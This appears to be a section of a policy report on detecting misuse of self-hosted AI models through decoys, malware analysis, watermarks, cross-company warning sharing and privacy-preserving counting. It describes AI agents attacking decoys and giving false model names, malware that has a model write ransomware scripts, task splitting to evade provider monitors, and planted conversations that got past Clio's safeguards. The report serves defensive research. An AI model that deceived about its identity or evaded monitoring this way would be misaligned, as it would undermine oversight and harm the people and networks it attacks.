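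### Decoy servers

A decoy server imitates a real service and records everyone who contacts it. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) used four decoys to study what strangers do when they find an open Ollama server. Over 84 days from June to September 2026, the decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

About 79% of the interactions were only requests for information about the service or its models. Most of the roughly 56,000 prompts were simple tests, such as a multiplication or a request to repeat a word. Only 19 were harmful, including a request for a methamphetamine recipe. Some visitors attacked the server itself, for example by trying to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Others tried to download abliterated models onto it.

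The 19 prompts are evidence that criminals were not sending large numbers of harmful requests to every open server. But they probably understate harmful use of real servers, because the decoys ran no model and gave only canned or very simple answers. A visitor who wanted real help would soon have noticed and left.

Decoys can also attract AI agents that are breaking into networks. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) presents decoys that reveal which model an agent runs on. One poses as a service that hands out passwords and keys. To get them, the agent has to name its model and write short texts, such as a log entry about planned maintenance.

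Agents often give false names. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models tested gave the name of the same old Claude model at least once. The researchers therefore accept the first valid name that isn't on a list of commonly borrowed ones. This method was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name.

If no name passes, a classifier examines the writing. It represents each text by how often short sequences of characters occur in it, then averages the texts from one attack into a fingerprint, *f*. Each known model *m* has a similar average, *T*ₘ, from earlier test attacks. The classifier picks the model with the highest value of

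cos(*f* − μ, *T*ₘ − μ),

where μ is the average of all the known fingerprints. Subtracting μ removes what the models have in common, and the cosine measures how closely the remaining differences match. Names and writing together identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs. When the researchers told six models to hide their identity, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped.

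These results are impressive, but the researchers ran the attacks themselves and knew the 15 candidate models. Even with 90% accuracy, a match with a rarely used model can easily be wrong. Suppose one of the 15 models is used in 2% of attacks, and the classifier's errors are spread evenly over the other candidates. In 1,000 attacks, it would attribute 18 to that model correctly and about 7 wrongly.

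Identifying the model also doesn't identify the operator or show where the model was running. An agent that uses DeepSeek might get its answers from DeepSeek's own service, from another host or from the operator's machine. Pasquini and colleagues cite one real campaign in which investigators could identify the model as DeepSeek because the attacker had accidentally exposed logs.

Decoys record an attack as it happens, which makes them faster than most other outside signals. But they record only agents that try to break into them, so they would miss a dating fraud or a weapons project.

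### PromptLock and malicious programs

Some malicious programs, like LameHug, call a model while they run, so researchers can find the prompts in their code. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts victims' files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock sent fixed prompts to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, then ran the scripts that the model wrote. The scripts searched the computer and could copy or encrypt files.

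ESET had found the PromptLock samples on VirusTotal, had not seen them in any attack, and thought the malware was a proof of concept or unfinished. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype, which they built to show that a model could carry out a whole ransomware attack. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because the researchers had uploaded it to VirusTotal themselves.

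ESET added this to its announcement on 3 September but still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. It had described the code accurately and been open about the lack of victims, but the sample was not evidence of criminal use. A file on VirusTotal proves only that somebody wrote the program and somebody uploaded it. To show that criminals used it, investigators would need a victim, a ransom demand or traces on a network that had been attacked. They had this kind of evidence for LameHug, which CERT-UA found in emails to real targets.

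A prototype can also end up in statistics about misuse. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), which states that the program caused no actual harm. Anyone who counted entries without reading them would include this academic experiment in the total.

Like SentinelOne, Google has searched VirusTotal for such programs. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) describes how it found another one, PromptFlux, by looking for code that called its Gemini model. A similar search for calls to Ollama could find programs that use a local model, along with many harmless ones. How soon a search finds a program depends on when somebody uploads a sample, which may be long after the first attack or, as with PromptLock, before any attack.

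Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* describes QuietVault, malware that steals passwords and keys using AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. If those tools ran a local model, the only record of the prompts would be on that computer.

The most important gap is malware that an attacker wrote with a model's help. The finished program does not need to call a model, so analysts have no prompts to find.

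### Reports from victims, platforms, banks and hotlines

Harm is sometimes the first thing that outsiders notice. Victims go to the police or their bank, social media platforms find fake accounts, and child-protection hotlines receive reports of abusive images. But these organisations usually can't tell whether the offender used a model, or which one.

If the studio behind the dating-app network had hosted its own model, Anthropic would have had no logs of the 25,000 people who talked with the personas, and investigators would have had to start from complaints. If 2% of the users had realised they were talking to a machine, and a tenth of those had reported it, there would have been 50 complaints, or two or three for each of the 20 apps. Those complaints might have gone to different police forces, banks and app stores.

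A bank or payment company could link some of these complaints if the money went to the same account, which would help it identify the operator, often better than a prompt could. But it would see only payments, and many people who paid might never complain. It also couldn't tell a network of AI personas from one staffed by people.

Social media platforms can link accounts using many of the same signals that a model provider uses, whichever model wrote the posts. This works for influence operations and spam because the operator has to publish on someone else's platform. It wouldn't have worked in the dating case, because the studio owned the apps.

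Hotlines are especially important because open-weight image models can produce child sexual abuse material offline. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material from the internet, as finding that offenders prefer open models for this reason. An offender who never shares the images may leave nothing for a hotline to find. Hotlines also can't infer the number of offenders from the number of images, since one person can make thousands.

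Reports of harm usually arrive late. A bank may hear of a fraud within days, but a victim may take months to recognise it or feel too ashamed to report it. The number of reports may also increase only because more people have learned where to report.

### Why the output rarely identifies the model

Identifying a model from its output wouldn't show investigators where it was running, and the identification itself is difficult. Pasquini and colleagues could make an agent write several texts of a known type and compare them with examples from known models. An investigator with a phishing email has only one short text, which the sender may have edited or translated. Thousands of derivatives share a few parent models, so their writing may be very similar. Asking the model to identify itself would be unreliable, because so many give another model's name.

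A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, could make this easier. One method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, then makes the model slightly favour one half. In *n* words of ordinary text, about half the words will come from the favoured halves. If a text contains *g* such words, its score is

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4).

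A text of 200 words with 140 favoured words scores about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. But a scam message may have only 20 words. If 14 of them were favoured, the same proportion, about 6% of unmarked messages of that length would score at least as high by chance, so a platform that treated this score as proof would wrongly flag nearly 58,000 of every million.

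A provider can apply this watermark to everything its service produces. Self-hosting users can switch it off, just as they can disable reporting software. A pattern trained into the weights is harder to remove, but further training or rewording can still make it undetectable. If rewording left 106 favoured words in the 200-word text, the score would fall to 0.85, which text without a watermark could easily reach by chance.

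Casper also mentions watermarking individual copies of a model, so that a mark in the output might lead to the person who downloaded that copy. But people often download models that someone else has repackaged. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, so a mark that survived repackaging might lead to one of those accounts rather than to the user.

Watermarks could still catch careless users, help platforms label AI-made images and suggest that the same model produced material in several cases, but a missing watermark doesn't show that material was made without AI. If the detection key is public, offenders can test whether they have removed the mark or add it to other people's work, while a secret key means that a bank or hotline has to ask the key's owner to check each item.

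### Comparison with a provider's logs

Platforms, banks and security firms would learn more by sharing their findings, but none of the outside signals would give them a full record of how people use self-hosted models.

| Signal | When it arrives | Detection | Attribution | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs | During use, or later if the provider keeps them | Can reveal an operation before it causes harm, but misses many | Account and payment data, which may be false | Countable on that service, apart from what its detectors miss |
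| Downloads, derivatives and modified models | Within days of a download or upload | Shows available tools, not operations | Sometimes names the uploader, not the user | Measures supply and rough popularity |
| Internet scans | Within a day, if daily | Finds open servers, rarely misuse | Network address, often a cloud company's | Counts open servers only |
| Decoys | During an attack | Finds intruders that contact a decoy | Network address and perhaps the model | Counts attacks on decoys only |
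| Malicious programs | When somebody uploads or finds a sample | Good if the program calls a model | Clues in the code; the author may not be an attacker | Poor, because samples aren't attacks |
| Reports of harm | Days to years afterwards | Good for visible harm, poor for preparation | Payments and platform accounts can identify the operator | Undercounts harm and rarely shows whether a model was used |
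| Watermarks | When somebody checks the output | Finds marked output, which may be harmless | May identify the model, rarely the user | Misses everyone who removes the mark |

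## Sharing warnings between companies

Some of the evidence one company lacks is in another company's records. If an operator plans with one model and makes videos with another, each provider has only part of the evidence, and a warning from one could help the other recognise the part it holds.

### Operators who use several models

The operators of a Russian influence campaign called Stop News used ChatGPT to write video scripts about Africa. They split some scripts into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT turn each into a prompt for a video model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) traces the resulting videos to TikTok, but OpenAI couldn't determine which company's model made them. The report also describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing emails and malware. These accounts researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI doesn't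 know whether they went ahead.

OpenAI and Anthropic each caught the same operator without knowing about the other's case. OpenAI shut down an influence operation in 2024 that it called A2Z. After Anthropic exposed another operation in 2025, OpenAI concluded that the same actor was behind both. OpenAI credits Anthropic's detailed public report for the match, so a vaguer report might have left the cases unconnected.

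A provider whose model refuses a request can also lose sight of an operation that continues elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI then found a hashtag from the report on several platforms. According to other status reports, the user's colleagues had experimented with DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this. If the user had not returned with the status report, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

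Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, said that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how operators who work with several AI tools use any one model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the cases don't show how common it is for operators to use several tools.

A monitor like Magnet can miss a task that an operator splits between two accounts, whether the accounts are at one provider or two. To notice a split across two providers, the providers would have to learn that both accounts belong to the same person and what each account obtained. That information is much more sensitive than a general warning about a new trick.

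### What a warning can contain

Companies can share four kinds of information, listed here from least to most sensitive:

| Signal | What a recipient can do with it | How a mistake can harm an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a method | Write a detection rule or test its own safeguards | The rule flags people who work in a similar way |
| Infrastructure, such as a domain or network address | Search its records for the same domain or address | The user shares the address with an offender, for example through a VPN |
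| Account identifier, such as an email address or payment card | Find the operator's account and investigate it | A victim of identity theft loses accounts at several companies |
| Conversation content | Search for the same prompts and judge their purpose | Strangers read private material, or legitimate work looks criminal out of context |

A company can describe a method of misuse to other companies without naming anyone. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who asked for harmless-looking pieces of code after ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests. Another provider could watch for that pattern without knowing who the developer was, but it would also find many ordinary programmers.

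Infrastructure is easier to search for but often inconclusive. OpenAI found that a group of Korean-language accounts overlapped with a security company's report on phishing attacks against diplomats in South Korea. The overlap was consistent with North Korean activity, but OpenAI did not consider it enough to attribute the accounts.

An account identifier can be much more specific. In the Chinese-language phishing case, somebody had registered at least one ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A company that received this address could check whether any of its customers used it. It would still need to rule out that the offender had taken over an innocent person's email account.

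Conversations hold the most evidence, and some of it concerns people who never used the model. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, the scammers used ChatGPT to write reports that identified each victim and estimated how much money they could extract. If OpenAI shared those conversations unedited with other companies, it would expose the victims too.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel for sharing warnings between AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit. All its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

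Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what the agreement covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats to models, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to them or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as profiling attackers and detecting misuse. By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements", but it has not published how many warnings members sent or how many operations they stopped as a result.

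Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were also using the forum to detect illicit distillation. That use fits the agreement well, because distillers gain access they are not entitled to. The dating-app network fits it poorly, because the studio did not need a jailbreak and romance fraud is not among the forum's examples of dangerous capabilities. Companies can still share such cases outside the forum. OpenAI and Meta have exchanged information about scammers, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company shares findings with governments and security partners when relevant.

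The forum includes only some of the companies that release or host open-weight models. Some members release open-weight models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft host models from other developers. But the members do not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, or independent hosts and routers such as Hugging Face and OpenRouter. The forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

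A host could use every kind of warning in the table, since it has customers and may have logs. The developer of a self-hosted model could use little more than the jailbreak warnings, and would have few observations to offer in return.

### Government and industry centres

In July 2025, the US AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. Companies in a sector such as banking or health use ISACs to exchange security warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026, an official said that talks were continuing and that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since, so it has no record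 to judge and no members that develop open-weight models.

Existing organisations would prefer to handle the sharing of warnings themselves. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own information-sharing centre, makes this case in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions (Meserole 2026, in *The AI Security Landscape*). Both organisations have an interest in being given this role. They are probably right that it would be faster, but existing relationships tend to leave out the smaller hosts.

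The US government has moved faster on software flaws. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a plan for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that a federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle had begun to receive this information and decide which fixes were most urgent. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury was responsible for setting up the clearinghouse, which seemed to focus at first on financial institutions. Companies can fix a flaw without knowing who might exploit it, so this exchange avoids most of the privacy problem, but it does nothing to connect one operator's accounts at two AI companies.

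In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents (CISA, 2025). But Geller noted in October 2026 that the agency had no visible role in the White House's newer AI task force (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). In November, the task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes (*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

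In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which includes open-weight models more clearly because its processes would apply equally to open and proprietary systems. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes confidential reports of incidents and near misses, followed by a joint analysis that doesn't assign blame. The exchange would mostly collect failures of AI systems, such as an agent accessing a computer it shouldn't. It is not designed to track people who misuse a model.

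Hersman (2026) writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that biology has no established channel between government and industry. Part of the difficulty is that the government classifies much of what it knows about people who seek biological weapons. An AI company may therefore not recognise a worrying request, and an intelligence agency may never hear about it.

### How security companies exchange indicators

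Security companies have much more practice at sharing warnings. They exchange indicators, which are facts that identify malicious activity, such as a domain, network address or file fingerprint. Many use a common format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which the standards body OASIS maintains.

A STIX indicator contains a pattern to search for and the date from which it is valid. For a phishing site, the pattern might be

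[domain-name:value = 'login-check.example']

The recipient's software can automatically compare the indicator with its network records. If it finds a match, the recipient can send back a "sighting" so that others know the site is still in use. The sender can add an expiry date, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a limit on who else may see the indicator. The sender can also revoke the indicator if it turns out to be wrong.

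A pattern can describe a sequence of events, such as a visit to a particular address followed within five minutes by the appearance of a particular file. Such patterns could help detect task decomposition, but only if the recipient can observe both events. If an operator gets one part of a task from another company's model, the recipient has no record of that part to match against the pattern.

AI companies could use STIX now to share the domains and servers behind an operation. OpenAI already shares indicators with industry partners after banning hackers' accounts. But an operator can change a network address in minutes, while changing a whole way of working is much harder, as the security analyst David Bianco argued in 2013 in his Pyramid of Pain ranking. A description of a method may therefore stay useful for longer than a list of addresses, even though it is less sensitive, but somebody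 has to turn the description into a detector.

### How platforms match known images

Child-protection organisations share information about files that somebody has already confirmed to be illegal:

1. An analyst confirms that an image shows child sexual abuse.
2. Software converts the image into a short code called a perceptual hash, which barely changes if someone resizes or recompresses the image.
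3. The organisation adds the hash to a list and gives the list to online platforms.
4. Each platform computes the hash of every image that users upload and compares it with the list.

US platforms must report any apparent abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The shared list contains no images, and a platform doesn't need to know who uploaded the original.

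PDQ, a method published by Meta, produces 256-bit hashes. Platforms usually treat two images as the same if their hashes differ in at most 31 bits. Two random 256-bit strings differ in 128 bits on average, and the chance that they differ in 31 or fewer is less than one in 10³⁶. Hashes of real images are not random, so false matches are more common than that, but the method still has a wide margin for error. If an analyst misjudges an image or somebody adds the wrong file, the resulting entry can still cause harm.

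### What Lantern adds

Offenders often meet a child on one service, then move the conversation to another, so neither company sees the whole crime. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched the Lantern programme in November 2023 to deal with this. Its members share hashes, as well as email addresses, usernames and keywords connected with accounts that broke their rules on child sexual exploitation.

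Lantern's signals are clues, so a company that receives one has to examine the account under its own rules before it acts. During the pilot, the file-storage service Mega shared web addresses it had connected to abuse. Meta investigated them and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

Lantern is the closer precedent for AI companies because it connects activity on different services and does not require the same file to turn up twice. But its members have the advantage that almost everyone agrees child sexual abuse is a crime, while AI companies' rules differ. Anthropic, for example, has removed accounts for writing ordinary campaign material. If it put those accounts on a shared list, another company might investigate people who had not broken that company's rules.

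### Why a divided task is harder to list

A hash list works because the files on it are illegal no matter who has them, whereas in task decomposition each part is harmless in most people's hands. Suppose companies listed the 40 parts of an attack, and one honest user in 10,000 asked for any given part each month. At a service with ten million users, each part would match about 1,000 honest people, so even software that found every match would not identify the attacker.

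The list would have to record who had asked for which parts. Each company would then tell its competitors about harmless requests from people it only suspected, before anyone could know whether the parts added up to an attack. An operator who registered under a different name at each company might still avoid detection.

Matching prompts across companies works better when operators reuse text. The LameHug malware sent fixed prompts, so a host that found them could have shared their fingerprints with other hosts. Companies could do the same with popular jailbreaks or the fixed instruction in Alibaba's distillation campaign. But an exact fingerprint fails if the operator changes one word, and a search for prompts with similar meanings also matches those of honest users.

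Child-protection hash lists have a similar gap for new material. If someone makes an abusive image with a self-hosted model, the image's hash will not be on any list until somebody finds the image and reports it.

### Privacy, competition and liability

Privacy law often treats conversations more strictly than other records. With some exceptions, the US Stored Communications Act bars the services it covers from disclosing the contents of communications, but it lets them give other customer records to private companies. Lawyers have not settled how far the Act covers chatbot conversations. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation protects email addresses as well as conversations. It recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but a list of suspected criminals may also fall under its stricter rules on criminal offences.

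Competition law complicates the sharing of warnings because the companies involved are rivals. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Technical facts about an attack don't help companies fix prices. An agreement to refuse the same customers is legally riskier, and distillation is the hardest case, since the customers that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want to keep out are also their competitors. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies give to the government.

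The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields US companies from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share cyber threat indicators under its rules. The Act lapsed in September 2025, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that some companies promised to keep sharing while others would not say whether they would. Congress revived the law for short periods, and in mid-November 2026 it was again close to expiry. Even when in force, it could protect a warning about stolen API keys but probably not one about a dating fraud, because it concerns computer security.

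ANCHOR-CI, which replaces an older government council, may offer less protection than its predecessor. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the new council leaves out the liability protections that had let executives discuss incidents openly. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry that companies would share less if telling each other about a problem also created a duty to report it to a regulator.

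### People on the list by mistake

Sharing a list can turn one company's mistake into a ban from every major service. Suppose a list of 10,000 people is 95% correct, and five companies automatically ban everyone on it. The 500 honest people on the list would each lose all five services. If each company investigated first and independently caught four out of five errors, each would wrongly ban about 100 people, and an honest person's chance of losing all five services would be 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

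The companies' investigations would rarely be that independent. Reviewers who see the same evidence, and know that another company has already banned the person, will tend to repeat any mistake that company made. If each company then reports its own ban to the others, a single error can look like five separate confirmations. A shared list should therefore record where each piece of evidence came from, so recipients don't count it twice.

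Some false entries would be deliberate. The Chinese user in OpenAI's February report described filing thousands of complaints against a dissident's replies on X to try to trigger the platform's automated enforcement. On another occasion, the user suggested that colleagues had attached AI-generated screenshots as evidence. The user also described using forged papers from a US county court to seek a takedown from a social media platform. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the false reports, though X had restricted the dissident's account. Anyone who could get a dissident onto a shared list wouldn't have to persuade each platform separately.

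A person listed by mistake may not know that the list exists. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed a father's account after he photographed his son's infection for a doctor. Google's software had flagged the photo as abuse, and the company refused to restore the account even after the police found no crime. With a shared list, the father might also have had to work out which company had made the mistake and persuade all the others to undo it.

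US credit reporting offers a partial solution. A lender that rejects someone because of a credit report has to name the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can dispute the entry. AI companies could adopt a similar rule, but real offenders would also learn that somebody had linked their accounts. The companies could reduce that risk by withholding the exact indicator and having a reviewer who had no part in the original decision hear the appeal. If an appeal succeeded, they would also have to notify every company that received the warning. They could send the correction using STIX, but each recipient would still have to reopen the accounts it had closed.

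## Counting and matching without reading conversations

Companies could protect more people's privacy if they exchanged only the answer to a particular question. They can measure how common a kind of misuse is by counting across many users, without naming anyone. Finding out whether accounts at two companies belong to the same operator requires matching particular accounts, which private counting can't do because it hides what any one person did. Matching has to single people out, so at best it can limit how many others it exposes.

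### Differential privacy

Even a total can reveal something about one person. Suppose a host announces that 200 customers have asked about a topic, then announces 201 after one new customer joins. Anyone who knows who joined, and that nobody else's record changed, can tell that the new customer asked about that topic.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to results. Let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets that differ only in that one includes a certain person's record and the other doesn't. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

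Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

When δ is zero, one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(ε). That factor is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 1.1 for ε = 0.1, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. A positive δ allows a small chance that this limit fails.

The limits add up when a company publishes several results about the same people. A weekly count at ε = 1 would reach a total of 52 in a year, which guarantees almost no privacy.

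### Finding 200 devices among a million

Imagine a million devices that run a model locally, 200 of which have used it for a certain kind of fraud. If the owners don't trust anyone with the true answers, each device can add its own noise. In a method called randomised response, a device gives its true answer with probability

*p* = exp(ε) / (exp(ε) + 1)

and the opposite answer the rest of the time. For ε = 1, *p* is about 73%, so a "yes" from any one device is weak evidence against its owner.

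If no device had committed fraud, the collector would expect about 268,941 false "yes" answers. The 200 real cases raise the expected number by only 92, while chance alone typically moves it by about 443. To estimate the number of real cases, the collector divides the surplus by 2*p* − 1, which magnifies the noise as well:

standard error = √(*np*(1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1) ≈ 443 / 0.462 ≈ 960

An estimate that is typically off by 960 can't distinguish 200 offenders from none.

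A trusted counter could instead collect the true answers and add noise once, to the total. With noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, the standard error is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1. The published number would fall between 195 and 205 more than 99% of the time, but the counter would hold a list of which 200 devices had sent a yes.

A larger population helps the first method, because the error grows only with the square root of the number of devices. With 100 million devices and the same rate of fraud, there would be 20,000 offenders and a standard error of about 9,600, so the signal would still be only about twice the noise. Few developers have that many users.

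### Counting without a single trusted counter

Secure aggregation produces an accurate total without letting any one company see the individual answers. *Prio* (2017) does this by splitting each answer between several servers. Suppose two servers do arithmetic modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits. A device whose answer is "yes", recorded as 1, might send the random number 640 to one server and 361 to the other. These add up to 1,001, which leaves 1, but neither number alone reveals anything about the answer. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and combining the two sums gives the number of "yes" answers. A real system would use a modulus larger than the number of devices.

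A dishonest device could send numbers that add up to 500 instead of 0 or 1. Prio therefore has each device attach a proof that its answer is valid, which the servers can check without learning the answer. In a test with five servers around the world, this made collection 5.7 times slower than with no privacy protection, while an earlier type of proof made it 267 times slower. The work would be minor for a phone or laptop, since answering 434 yes-or-no questions took 26 milliseconds of computation.

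The servers could still recover every answer by pooling their numbers, so independent organisations have to run them. An exact total can also reveal one person's answer if most of the others are fake. An attacker who controls 999 of the 1,000 devices in a count can subtract those devices' answers from the total to get the answer from the only real one. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy in which each device adds a little noise, so that the total ends up about as noisy as if a trusted counter had added the noise.

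With Prio, the operator must decide in advance what to count. Threshold reporting can find a value that nobody has listed, if enough devices send it. *STAR* (Davidson, Genereux and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, designed at Brave, a browser company. Each device encrypts its value with a key derived from that value and attaches one piece of the key. Once a set number of devices have sent the same value, the server has enough pieces to rebuild the key and read the value. In the researchers' measurements, the system was 1,773 times faster and 24 times cheaper to run than the best existing alternative.

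If the LameHug malware had run its model on victims' computers, threshold reporting could in principle have exposed its fixed prompts. But a prompt with one word changed counts as a different value, and any value below the threshold stays hidden, as with Clio's minimum cluster size. Someone who guesses a value can also test whether a single other device reports it, by sending all but one of the required copies and seeing whether the threshold is reached.

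### What the noise costs in chatbot data

Conversations are harder to count than yes-or-no answers because nobody knows all the topics beforehand. Clio relies on informal safeguards, and Annamalai and colleagues got past them with planted conversations, which is the main argument for a mathematical limit. Urania, the system that Liu and colleagues built at Google, enforces one in four steps:

1. It groups the conversations around cluster centres that it has chosen with a noisy version of *k*-means.
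2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each of a sample of conversations, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. A language model writes a description of each cluster from its most frequent keywords alone.

The last model never sees a conversation, so a planted instruction can't make it repeat one.

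Liu and colleagues then checked how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. The total ε in the table is the sum of the settings for all the noisy steps, including one that builds the keyword list.

| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. Liu and colleagues label the ε = 5 setting "high privacy", yet it still allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely. At ε = 17, the factor is about 24 million. These are worst cases, and the real leakage is probably far smaller, but the settings that kept most of the topics offered only a weak privacy guarantee.

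Language models that compared the descriptions preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time, but both sets scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the noisy clustering leaves out certain types of conversation, though they couldn't determine which. Rare misuse is a likely candidate.

Far more data makes the trade-off easier. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million real conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. It kept the total ε at or below 0.04, so one conversation could make a result at most about 4% more likely. Random sampling helps keep ε this low, because an observer can't be sure that any given conversation was in the sample.

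The researchers still obtained roughly 800 clusters, on subjects such as restaurant menus and pictures of people in Brazil football shirts. Because of the noise, they could not precisely compare how wordy prompts were across categories, and they dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. They were studying ordinary use, and they kept only the recreational clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press and social media, so this part of the study could not have uncovered an unfamiliar kind of misuse.

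Trends are also hard to follow with Urania, because each analysis produces its own clusters. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes counting concepts from a list that the analyst fixes in advance. Each record adds at most one unit to the counts, which can be split among several concepts, and each user's total contribution is capped. With a cap of 5 and ε = 1, Laplace noise would give each count a standard error of about 7. Two hosts using the same list could compare their results, or one host could compare this month with last month. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and on product and restaurant reviews, but not on chatbot conversations.

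The cap on how much each user can change the result protects users, but it also hides heavy misuse by a single account. An account with 10,000 fraudulent conversations contributes no more than one with five. Better engineering can't remove this problem, because any limit that covers every user also covers offenders. Urania limits the effect of each conversation instead of each user, which would make a prolific offender more visible but gives honest heavy users less protection.

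### Why hashing an email address is not enough

To find an operator who has accounts at two companies, the companies could compare email addresses or phone numbers. They might try to hide these by exchanging hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the originals. Nobody can work out the original directly from a good hash, but the recipient can hash every candidate and look for matches. A computer that tests a billion candidates a second would get through all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds. Email addresses are more varied, but the recipient could start with the many that have leaked in data breaches.

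Mixing a secret value into each hash would stop outsiders from testing guesses against the lists. But the two companies need the same secret for their hashes to match, so each could still test guesses against the other's list.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection avoids the shared secret by giving each company its own. In one common version, a function *H* turns each identifier into a number. The companies then raise these numbers to secret powers, *a* for provider A and *b* for provider B, in a type of arithmetic where working out the power from the result is infeasible.

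1. A computes *H*(*x*)ᵃ for each identifier *x* on its list and sends the results to B.
2. B raises each result to the power *b* and returns them in the same order.
3. B computes *H*(*y*)ᵇ for each identifier *y* on its own list, shuffles the results and sends them to A.
4. A raises those to the power *a* and looks for values that appear in both sets.

An identifier on both lists produces the same final value for A and B, because the powers can be applied in either order. For example, suppose *H*(*x*) = 4, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, and only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. A computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18, to B, who raises it to the fifth power and gets a remainder of 3. B computes 4⁵ = 1,024 and sends the remainder, 12, to A, who cubes it and also gets a remainder of 3. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent, since anyone could work out *a*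 and *b* by hand with numbers this small.
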